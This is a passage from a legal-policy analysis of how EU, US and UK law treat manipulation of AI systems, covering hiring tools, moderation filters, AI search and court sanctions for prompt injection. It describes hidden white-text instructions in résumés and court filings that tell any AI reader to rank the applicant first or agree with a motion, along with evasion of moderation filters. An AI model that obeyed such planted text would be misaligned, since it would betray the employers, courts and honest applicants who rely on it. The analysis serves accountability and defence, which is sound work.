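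The fraud exclusion may also keep some defences out of the high-risk category, such as a lender's tool for spotting doctored loan applications. Hiring has no such exclusion, so a hidden-text detector that an employer uses to reject applicants is arguably high-risk, because it filters job applications. That classification seems right, since even a good detector flags some honest people.

### The exception for preparatory tasks

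Article 6(3) removes a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment;
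- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A screening tool in effect decides the outcome of every application that a recruiter never opens. A vendor could still describe almost any such tool as preparation for a decision, because the recruiter makes the final choice.

The Act closes most of this gap by making a listed system high-risk whenever it profiles people. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that scores candidates does this almost by definition. The exception therefore suits simpler software that sorts files into folders, translates a CV or turns a PDF into plain text.

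Hidden text gets into the scoring tool's input when software converts the PDF to plain text. A company that sells only the extraction software can probably rely on the exception, in which case the security requirements in Article 15 would not apply to its product. The provider of the scoring tool would then have to deal with the hidden text.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exception. They must document their reasoning before they sell the system, and they must register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, kept both duties but shortened the database entry by removing the provider's summary of its grounds for claiming the exception. National authorities can still request the full assessment. A rejected applicant who looks up the system will see which condition the provider relied on, but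 not its reasons.

### What Article 15 leaves open

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. The fifth covers attacks and calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned model components, breaches of confidentiality and "adversarial examples or model evasion". The fifth paragraph doesn't name prompt injection, but instructions hidden in a résumé fit its description of inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

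Nolte and colleagues identify several difficulties with this text. One is that the Act separates accidents (robustness) from attacks (cybersecurity), while machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both. The same fault in a system can therefore fall under either paragraph, depending on whether anyone meant to exploit it. For example, the text extracted from an application may include words that no human reader sees. This is a robustness problem if a file converter left scraps of a watermark there, but a cybersecurity problem if the applicant hid a list of skills. A provider has to prepare for both and often can't tell them apart.

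The Act also regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. A system includes the extraction software, the instructions to the model and the recruiter's screen. The browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 showed that added safeguards can stop most attacks without changing the model. A provider might therefore comply with a weak model by removing hidden text before the model reads it, or fail with a strong one because its software never compares the extracted text with the visible page. A model's published attack rates are therefore only partial evidence of whether a system complies.

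Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act doesn't specify what "appropriate" and "consistent" mean. A screening tool might count as consistent if it gives the same résumé the same score twice, if its accuracy holds steady from year to year, or if it works equally well for every group of applicants. These standards can conflict. An update that makes a tool more resistant to hidden text may also change the scores of honest applicants, as the defences tested by Mu and colleagues did.

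Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, treats the strength of a system's protections as something to assess in context rather than as pass or fail. It gives the maximum fine for a breach as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider therefore risks a large fine under a standard that doesn't specify exactly how strong its protections must be. Regulators will probably find it easier to act against a provider that never tested for hidden text than against one that tested and accepted a 10% attack success rate.

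### Is a job applicant an "unauthorised third party"?

The cybersecurity paragraph protects systems against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. An applicant who hides text in a résumé is clearly trying to change the output, but it is less clear whether they are an unauthorised third party. The Act defines neither "unauthorised" nor "third party".

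There is a reasonable argument that the applicant is not an unauthorized third party. The employer invited the application, so the applicant had permission to submit a file. The GDPR's definition of "third party" also excludes the person whose data is being processed, in this case the applicant. If a court applied that definition, the cybersecurity paragraph would cover a stranger who tampered with the résumé but not the applicant who wrote it.

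The opposite reading is stronger. The GDPR uses its definition to determine who may handle personal data, which has little to do with attacks on a model. In the AI Act, a third party more naturally means anyone other than the provider and the deployer. Permission to submit a résumé also doesn't include permission to give instructions to the employer's software. Most importantly, the same paragraph lists adversarial examples, and the people who submit these are usually allowed to submit something. Spammers, for example, are allowed to send email, and forum users are allowed to post. If permission to submit text were enough to exclude them, the reference to adversarial examples would protect very few text systems.

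The attacker must also exploit a vulnerability. Hidden text does this because the software extracts words that a recruiter can't see. An ordinary lie about a degree doesn't, because it would fool the recruiter just as well. A visible instruction to the model to rank the candidate first is a less clear case. Anyone can read it, but only the model is likely to follow it, so it arguably exploits a weakness of the system too.

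No court will have applied these words to a screening tool before the duties take effect. A provider would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, under which an applicant is not a third party, because the robustness paragraph would still require the system to be as resilient as possible to inconsistencies that come from its interaction with people. Text in the file that is invisible on the page is an obvious example.

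### Duties beyond the model

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Hidden text in résumés is clearly foreseeable, because researchers and journalists have written about it extensively. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This is the closest thing to a minimum standard for resisting attacks, but the provider sets the thresholds itself.

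The process covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It excludes the employer's cost of hiring someone who invented their skills. It includes an honest applicant's lost interview only if the loss affects a fundamental right, such as equal treatment or the freedom to seek work. A provider could accept that a few applicants will manipulate the system successfully, on the ground that this harms no identifiable group. An authority might disagree, but it would have to argue that a fundamental right is at risk, not just that the outcome is unfair.

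Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust its output too much, and disregard or reverse a result. This helps against hidden text if the recruiter judges the original résumé before seeing the score. It helps much less if the recruiter sees only a ranked list. Article 14 doesn't set how many low-ranked applications someone must read, so a recruiter with the power to reverse any score could still never look beyond the first page.

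Under Article 26, a deployer such as an employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also report serious incidents, as providers must under Article 73.

A deployer must ensure that its input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as it controls that data. An employer controls which file types it accepts and, in some products, whether it keeps the original file, but not what applicants write. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to repair the harm. An employer that discovers in month eight that hidden text determined a shortlist may no longer have the records that would show who should have been on it.

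### A draft standard to give "appropriate" a meaning

Product safety laws often state a goal and leave the method to technical standards. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research service, describes how the Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies, assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider then follows the standard, its system is legally presumed to comply unless an authority shows that it does not.

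CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (May 2026), a draft standard numbered prEN 18282, deals with attacks. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI in high-risk systems and leaves ordinary matters such as server security to other standards. Under the draft, a provider first identifies the conditions its system will operate in, then the system's vulnerabilities, the threats and the risks. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents the result. For each main type of attack, the draft sorts measures into five groups: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

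The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Its chapter on testing covers adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, when a system should be retested, and acceptance criteria. All of these would make attack rates easier to compare. But the acceptance criteria take up less than a page in a standard meant for everything from résumé screening to medical devices, so a supplier of recruitment software is unlikely to learn from them whether a rate of 2% or 10% is good enough.

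The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another, if it justifies the choice in its documentation. The draft says that nobody can eliminate every risk and aims for an "appropriate" level of security, but the standard was supposed to clarify what "appropriate" means. Some of this flexibility is unavoidable because the defences are still immature. However, the JRC wants standards clear enough for others to verify compliance, and notes that guidance and recommendations alone can't support the presumption of conformity.

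The draft defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later reads. But nearly all the manipulated résumés that Zhang and colleagues found contained hidden data and no instructions. Hidden data may still fall under the draft's definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. However, a provider that tested only for embedded instructions could follow the definition of indirect prompt injection and still miss most of the manipulation that applicants attempt.

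The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, closed in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC warn that the draft may change without notice and that nobody should call it a European Standard. Before it can support any presumption of compliance, the committee must address the comments and approve a final text, and the Commission must assess that text.

The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, if it falls under that law and meets the conditions in it. A recital of the AI Act adds that the provider's risk assessment should consider attempts to change the system's behaviour, including through weaknesses specific to AI. This should prevent a provider from complying by securing its servers while ignoring hidden text.

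### The new dates, and what binds employers until then

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply. Legislators delayed the duties because they judged that the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, which include those for hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The delay covers the duties of employers and lenders as well as those of providers.

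A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A screening tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

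This grace period gives providers a reason to leave weaknesses unfixed, because rebuilding a tool to resist a new attack may end its exemption. The problem may be small, since companies often replace the language models inside their products, and a new model could well count as a significant change. But the European Union's regulation doesn't settle how large a change has to be to count, so some providers will probably argue that a new model is routine maintenance.

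Until the duties apply, the main protection for people in the EU is Article 22 of the GDPR. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

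The law's reach depends on what "alone" means. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a score that determines which applications a recruiter reads could be an automated decision about the applicants whose applications go unread. But the case concerned credit, and an employer could argue that its recruiters were free to read further down the list.

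Article 22 of the GDPR helps people whom a filter wrongly rejects, because they can ask for a human to look again. It helps much less when someone else's manipulation caused the rejection. The honest applicant's score may be accurate and only their rank wrong, so a human who reviews that one file will find no error. The regulation's duty to keep personal data secure is also hard to apply, since an applicant who pads their own résumé hasn't broken into anything or altered anyone else's data.

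### Three sets of American rules

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions. It covered employment, lending, insurance and essential government services, among other areas, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies more on notice, explanation and human review than on a general duty of care. Because Colorado has changed its plans repeatedly, employers should check the date and their duties in the official text before relying on any summary.

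The 2024 law gave a company a defence if it discovered a violation through adversarial testing, or in certain other ways, and then corrected it. This gave companies an incentive to attack their own systems to find discrimination, but the law did not require those systems to withstand attacks by anyone else.

California has two sets of rules. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems used in hiring and promotion. If an applicant sues, whether the employer tested for bias, and how well, can count as evidence. Employers must also keep applications and data from automated systems for four years. The rule is meant to support discrimination claims, but the records would also let an employer remove hidden text from applications and work out who lost an interview because of it, long after the EU's six-month minimum for keeping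 logs had passed.

California's privacy regulations require businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, to comply by 1 January 2027. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, and people have a right to learn how it reached its result and, in many cases, to opt out. The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they don't cover agencies that pay out public benefits.

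The regulations come closest to addressing manipulation in a provision that lets a business leave information out of its notices if publishing it would weaken its ability to resist malicious, deceptive or fraudulent acts. An employer could use this provision to avoid disclosing how its hidden-text detector works. Another provision might help applicants, because it lets an employer refuse to let them opt out of certain hiring tools only if the tools work for their intended purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant could argue that a tool doesn't work if a line of white text can put anyone at the top of the ranking, though the rule doesn't mention such attacks.

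Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A statement that the applicant's score was too low is not enough, and the rule has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

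An explanation can expose some errors. If a lender's model misread a letter or reacted to a stray phrase in it, the stated reason may look wrong to the applicant. But the rule won't reveal a successful attack, because an applicant who manipulates the model into approving a loan has no refusal to challenge. The lender usually bears the loss, at least at first, because giving one person a loan doesn't take a place from another applicant, as giving someone an interview does.

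### Should a law name manipulation?

Apart from the AI Act, these rules cover resistance to manipulation only through general duties. The best argument for this approach is that attacks change faster than statutes. The AI Act's list of attacks dates from 2024 and doesn't name prompt injection, although lawyers can fit it under a broader phrase. A duty to make accurate and fair decisions applies whatever the cause of an error, and an applicant who loses an interview is harmed just as much by a software fault as by an attack. A general duty also means that a small employer doesn't have to follow research on adversarial machine learning.

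Most of the American duties, however, aren't general in this sense. They prohibit discrimination or require an explanation, and manipulation can do serious harm without the employer breaching either duty. In the earlier example, an employer has 1,000 applicants and offers ten interviews. If half the applicants are women, and five women and five men get all ten interviews through manipulation, the employer has interviewed 1% of the women and 1% of the men. An audit comparing those rates would show no disparity, although 990 honest applicants had no chance. The employer could also truthfully explain to each of them that other candidates scored higher.

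Companies also tend to test for the problems that a law names. An employer that faces lawsuits over biased hiring tools will pay for a bias audit, but the auditor has no reason to look for hidden white text. A law could require providers to test whether people with a stake in the result can change it by altering their own documents, and to count the honest people whom the defences reject. That wording would cover hidden orders, hidden skills and new techniques, without a list that would soon be out of date.

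## What must platforms and search engines do about manipulation of their systems?

In the EU, the duties of platforms and search engines come mainly from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The AI Act's security requirements generally don't apply to content moderation or web search, because it doesn't list them as high-risk uses. Unlike most of the rules for hiring and credit, the Digital Services Act explicitly mentions manipulation. It requires the largest services to study how people manipulate them and reduce the resulting risks, but sets no maximum failure rate for a filter.

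### Which services have to study manipulation

These duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population, once the European Commission has designated them "very large". Its list, updated in November 2026, includes YouTube, TikTok, Amazon's shop and three search engines (Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT). Twitch isn't on the list, so it doesn't have to study how people evade AutoMod, but the Act's general rules on reporting and complaints still apply to it.

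ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the list when the Commission added it on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but doesn't always do so. The new duties start in January 2027 and clearly cover the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for also treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

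The scope of the designation matters because different attacks affect different parts of ChatGPT. A planted web page, such as Germain's hot-dog ranking, influences ChatGPT through its search function. Poisoned training data could distort an answer that involves no search, and OpenAI might argue that it doesn't have to assess that risk. The text of the designation decision may resolve this, but the Commission had not published it by early November.

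Anthropic's Claude is not on the list, although Caville and colleagues steered its recommendations in half their trials. The Act therefore treats two products with the same weakness very differently, depending on how many people use them.

### What counts as manipulation

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires designated services to assess "systemic risks" every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Services must consider how their moderation and ranking systems affect each risk. They must also consider the effect of "intentional manipulation", such as inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service.

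A platform would have a weak case for leaving ordinary evasion, such as someone misspelling a slur by hand from a real account, out of its Article 34 assessment. Such evasion doesn't obviously fit either of the article's two examples, which concern bots and fake accounts, but the examples follow the word "including", so they aren't the only kinds of manipulation covered. The platform also has to consider the weaknesses of its moderation system, whoever exploits them.

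It would also leave out much of what evaders do. *Moderating manipulation* (Mattheis and Kingdon, 2023) describes how extremists use a platform's ordinary features, with no need for bots, to get past automated moderation. They replace banned phrases with number codes, join communities with overlapping interests so that their posts look innocent, and spread their ideas by selling merchandise.

The word "systemic" is a more serious limit. One false hotel recommendation isn't a systemic risk. But if businesses routinely planted text that changed an AI search engine's recommendations, the service would struggle to justify omitting this from its risk assessment, because Article 34 counts consumer protection among the fundamental rights at stake. The Act doesn't specify how common manipulation must become before a service has to assess it.

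Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a service finds. The service can, for example, test and adapt its algorithms or improve its moderation, and it must consider how its measures affect freedom of expression. It can therefore comply even if some people still evade its filter.

Regulators have not yet turned this into a benchmark. In July 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, published its second report on systemic risks. It drew on the published risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines. The Board describes their countermeasures but doesn't call any of them good practice or judge whether anyone complied. Platforms therefore can't use the report to determine whether their filters resist evasion well enough.

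### What published error rates leave out

Article 15 requires all but the smallest platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms must report twice a year and break the indicators down by official EU language. The Article doesn't define accuracy, so platforms have some freedom to choose what they measure.

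The share of automated removals that the platform later reverses on appeal is a convenient measure, but it hardly changes when users evade the filter. In the earlier example of 10,000 violating posts, suppose that the filter also removes 500 harmless posts both before and after some users learn to evade it, and that 100 of their authors appeal and win in each period.

| | Before users adapt | After users adapt |
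|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 500 | 500 |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 100 | 100 |
| Published error rate | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Violating posts missed | 5% | 20% |

The published rate barely changes while the share of missed posts quadruples, because authors appeal only when their posts are removed. It also understates the harm to honest users, since 400 of the 500 authors whose harmless posts were removed never appealed.

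A platform can estimate how many violating posts its filter missed by having people check a random sample of what is online. Meta and YouTube have published estimates of this kind, based on samples of what users view. These estimates include posts that evaded the filter only if reviewers recognise them as violations. A reviewer who doesn't know an extremist number code, for example, will count a post that uses it as harmless. A precise estimate also needs a large sample. If the filter missed 2,000 violations among a million posts, a random sample of 10,000 will usually contain between 12 and 29 of them, so the platform's estimate of the total could be anywhere from 1,200 to 2,900.

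Even a good sample mixes deliberate evasion with ordinary mistakes. To separate them, a platform could alter posts that it knows break the rules and report how many get through. It could also count how often a user whose post was blocked reposts it with altered spelling a few minutes later. Article 15 doesn't explicitly require either figure. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a civil society review of the platforms' second round of risk reports, calls for measurable indicators that would let outsiders verify whether countermeasures work.

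### The AliExpress fine

The Commission's July 2026 decision against the online marketplace AliExpress suggests that relying on a measure that overstates how well moderation works can itself be a breach. The Commission fined the company €550 million, the largest penalty under the Act so far. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that AliExpress measured its moderation with a single number, which did not properly show how well the system kept illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in a similar form. The Commission's own tests found large numbers of illegal products still in circulation.

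The decision also dealt with a simple form of evasion, in which sellers could avoid AliExpress's product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. The company had too few staff to catch them. This is close to an adversarial input, because a person looking at the listing would easily see that the category was wrong.

Alterations of this kind seem to be common in online shopping. The Board's report also described sellers who change their listings or return under new identities after a removal (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). AliExpress disputes the fine, telling the Associated Press that it was disproportionate and ignored the company's improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

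Two later cases are similar, but the Commission's findings in them are only preliminary and the companies can still respond. In November it found that the marketplace Temu's system for matching new listings to ones it had already rejected was not focused enough on unsafe products. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu also punished individual shops instead of the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one shop could carry on in another. In December the Commission accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that the accusation covers AI-made impersonations of public figures and fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk.

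These cases show that the Commission will test a platform's defences itself and scrutinise its figures. However, they mostly concern goods and advertisements, and the Commission has yet to fine a platform because people evaded its hate-speech filter. A filter for speech will make mistakes that a filter for counterfeit goods can avoid, because a slur may be abuse in one post and a quotation in another, while a counterfeit handbag is illegal however it is described.

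### Explanations and appeals

People whose posts a filter wrongly blocks have clearer rights. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the user specific reasons and say whether it used automation. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't rely on automation alone.

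An appeal is most useful if the user can explain the context, for instance that a post quotes a slur to object to it. Until recently, users of Facebook and Instagram could appeal but could not give their reasons. At the end of November 2026, Meta promised the Commission that it would accept a written explanation and up to three attachments, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The company has four months to make the change.

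Article 20 also protects the targets of abuse that evades a filter. Someone who reports a disguised insult can complain if the platform decides to leave it up, and the same rule about staff applies. But someone has to notice and report the insult first, so the people the filter was meant to protect must do part of the work of finding what it missed.

Explaining moderation decisions to users can also help those who are trying to evade moderation. A platform might prefer to hide a suspicious post without telling its author, so that the author doesn't learn that the disguise failed. Article 17 largely rules this out. It makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which covers the typical spammer but not someone who writes coded hate speech. The platform probably loses little, since an evader can use a second account to check whether a post is visible.

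These rights are poorly suited to search. Article 17 applies to hosting services and Article 20 to online platforms, and it is unclear how far either covers search engines. If a hotel drops out of an AI answer because a competitor planted text, the search engine has not removed any of the hotel's content, so the hotel has no decision to appeal.

### Auditors and researchers

Under Article 37, very large services must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor has to check compliance with the Act, including the risk assessment, and can demand access to data and premises. The Article doesn't expressly require the auditor to attack the filter, so an audit could confirm that a platform followed its own procedure for assessing evasion without revealing how often evasion succeeds.

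Article 40 lets outside researchers apply for internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites by taking their readers. Researchers could make a similar request to measure how often users repost blocked messages with altered spelling. A service can ask the regulator to change a request that would create a serious security weakness or expose trade secrets.

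Researchers also have a right to data that is already public, and the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing such access. But access to data doesn't include permission to test a live system. Even if Twitch were on the list, Article 40 would not have stopped it from banning the bots that Shukla and colleagues used to send test messages.

### Britain's codes on automated detection

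The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms and search services to reduce the risks from illegal content and from content that harms children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying with the duties they cover. A company may use other methods if it can show that they meet the law's requirements. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

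Under British law, Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias automated detection technology is before recommending it in a code. Ofcom also can't use a code to recommend scanning private messages.

Ofcom's first codes, which took effect in March 2025, are most specific about known images of child sexual abuse. They recommend that certain services compare uploads with digital fingerprints of those images, using a method that still recognises a slightly altered copy. The service has to balance precision (the share of matches that are correct) against recall (the share of these images that it detects), and have people review an appropriate share of the matches. Ofcom had also proposed keyword detection for some kinds of fraud. A fixed list of keywords would have been about the easiest filter to evade, and the final codes don't include the proposal.

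In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that more services use automated tools to find several kinds of illegal content, where sufficiently accurate, effective and unbiased tools exist. Its current codes may differ from this proposal. The condition on tool quality helps protect users from filters that wrongly flag legal content. But it could also free platforms from any duty to use a tool that people easily evade, because such a tool may not count as effective.

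Ofcom has said that a generative AI tool that searches several websites or databases can count as a search service. The provider's duties would then mainly concern illegal content and content harmful to children, so they would not usually cover an invented claim about the best hotel in town. Consumer law may cover some of these claims. Since April 2025, British businesses that publish consumer reviews have had to take reasonable steps against fake ones, although that rule was not written for text aimed at a language model.

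### Why American law requires so little

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users write, so the platform usually isn't liable when a disguised threat gets past its filter. Another provision of the section protects the platform when it removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Neither protection depends on how well the filter works. An AI search engine that writes its own answers may not be able to rely on the first protection.

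Congress could change Section 230, but the First Amendment would still limit what Congress could require of platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two disputes over state laws back to the lower courts and explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A law that ordered platforms to remove lawful but hateful posts, or to stop removing them, would face a serious constitutional challenge.

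Even a duty to report can fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish only a filter's error rate might survive, because the figure is factual. But counting the errors requires deciding which posts were hateful, and that decision would also be controversial.

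Congress can require more where the material has little constitutional protection. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If an uploader crops the image, the copy is no longer identical, and the victim may have to send a new request.

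### How much should platforms publish?

Platforms often argue that disclosing details of their filters would help people evade them. This argument is strong for a list of blocked words, the exact threshold or a set of successful attacks, any of which would save an evader a lot of work. It is much weaker for an overall success rate, which shows that evasion works but not how. Mattheis and Kingdon point out that automated moderation can be predictable from its actions, so evaders can learn about a filter by watching what it does. They also note that companies disclose so little about their tools that it is difficult to judge whether those tools work. This secrecy may therefore hinder researchers more than evaders.

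Publishing some figures could help both abusive users and the people they target. A breakdown by language, for example, might show that a filter is much worse in Maltese than in German. An abusive user could exploit that, but only to reach people who read Maltese. Those readers have a good reason to want the figure published, because the filter fails to protect them.

The Digital Services Act already lets services cut passages from the public versions of their risk assessments and audit reports if publication would create significant security weaknesses. But they must send the complete versions to the Commission and the national regulator, with their reasons for the cuts. The public then depends on those regulators to notice when a company has hidden a bad result rather than a dangerous detail.

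Pressure to resist evasion can also lead platforms to remove too much. A company that risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for leaving illegal content up may accept a few thousand wrongly deleted posts as a precaution. When the Commission announced the AliExpress fine, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that "scale is not an excuse". If regulators applied that principle to speech without equal concern for wrongful removals, platforms would have an incentive to use the strictest filter.

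The Act discourages over-removal through the duty to consider free expression and the right to appeal, and Meta's promise to accept explanations shows that the Commission takes appeals seriously. But all three fines so far, against X, Temu and AliExpress, were for other failings. Regulators could make over-removal more visible by asking platforms to test for missed abuse and wrongful removal at the same threshold. The first test would use disguised abuse, and the second would use harmless posts that quote, explain or reclaim sensitive words.

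## Who is accountable when a manipulated system causes harm?

A regulator can fine a company for weak defences without showing that they caused anyone's loss. Someone who has lost a lawsuit, a job or money because of hidden text needs a particular person or company to hold responsible. The candidates are usually whoever planted the text, the deployer that relied on the system, the provider that sold it, and the developer of the model inside it. The first court rulings on hidden text punished the people who planted it.

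### A line of white text in a Brazilian petition

A farm worker sued his employer in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, for about R$842,500 in overtime and other payments. The petition his lawyers filed contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to contest the claim superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. On 12 May 2026, Judge Luis Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior fined the two lawyers about R$84,250, which was 10% of the value of the claim and half the legal maximum.

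The court used Galileu, a generative AI tool built by another Brazilian labour court, and accounts differ on how the text was caught. The builder's statement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), says Galileu detected the text, blocked it and alerted the judge, who checked it himself. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, credits a court clerk who changed the font colour. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, writes that the court noticed something odd about the document. The judgment, as reported in Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026), mostly supports the builder. It says Galileu identified the text while processing the petition and the court then changed the font colour to reveal it.

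Judge Santos Junior held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document, whether or not the text had any effect. The text had none, because the employer never answered the claim. The judge didn't punish the worker, since only a lawyer can draft a petition. The worker still won part of his claim.

The fine is more controversial, because Brazil's civil procedure code normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar association. Santos Junior reasoned that the code protects lawyers while they defend a client, and that sabotaging a court's software is not part of that defence. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino accept this reasoning in a paper in CONPEDI's *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias I* (2026), but warn that judges could extend it to fine lawyers for any conduct they consider improper. Other scholars they cite think the judge should not have set the protection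 aside.

According to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, the lawyers denied trying to manipulate the judge, said the text was aimed at the other side's reply, and said they would appeal. The wording supports their claim about the target, since defendants, not judges, contest petitions. But that still means they tried to sabotage their opponent's defence. The bar association suspended both for 30 days.

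Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that one of the two also said she was the other's former partner, practised in different areas of law and had no access to the file before the judgment. If so, she was fined for a petition that carried her name but she had never read. Even in a court filing, which someone has to sign, it can be hard to establish who hid the text.

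More cases followed in Brazil. In June an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 against another lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). By October, Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a defence lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

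### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott sued a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut without a lawyer, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. In July 2026, he filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type for any AI model to agree with the motion and reverse a court clerk's earlier refusal. Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*). After the judge warned against hidden text, Elliott hid more, including a joke on the morning of the hearing.

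Elliott called the instructions an audit of the court. In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott argued that they could do no harm, because nobody would find them if the court used no AI, and the court's response would prove the point if it did. A harmless signal would have been enough for an audit, but Elliott's text asked for a favourable result, as did the hidden prompts that some researchers defended as traps for AI reviewers. Spader didn't believe the explanation and pointed out that Elliott could have addressed any AI system in plain, visible words.

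The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions did not influence any ruling, but for Spader "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side can neither see nor answer. He doesn't object to AI as such. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) notes that Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian judgment and an AI feature in the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. Connecticut had adopted rules on AI in court filings only two months earlier, but they deal with false output such as invented citations, so Spader relied on the much older duty of good faith and on the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings.

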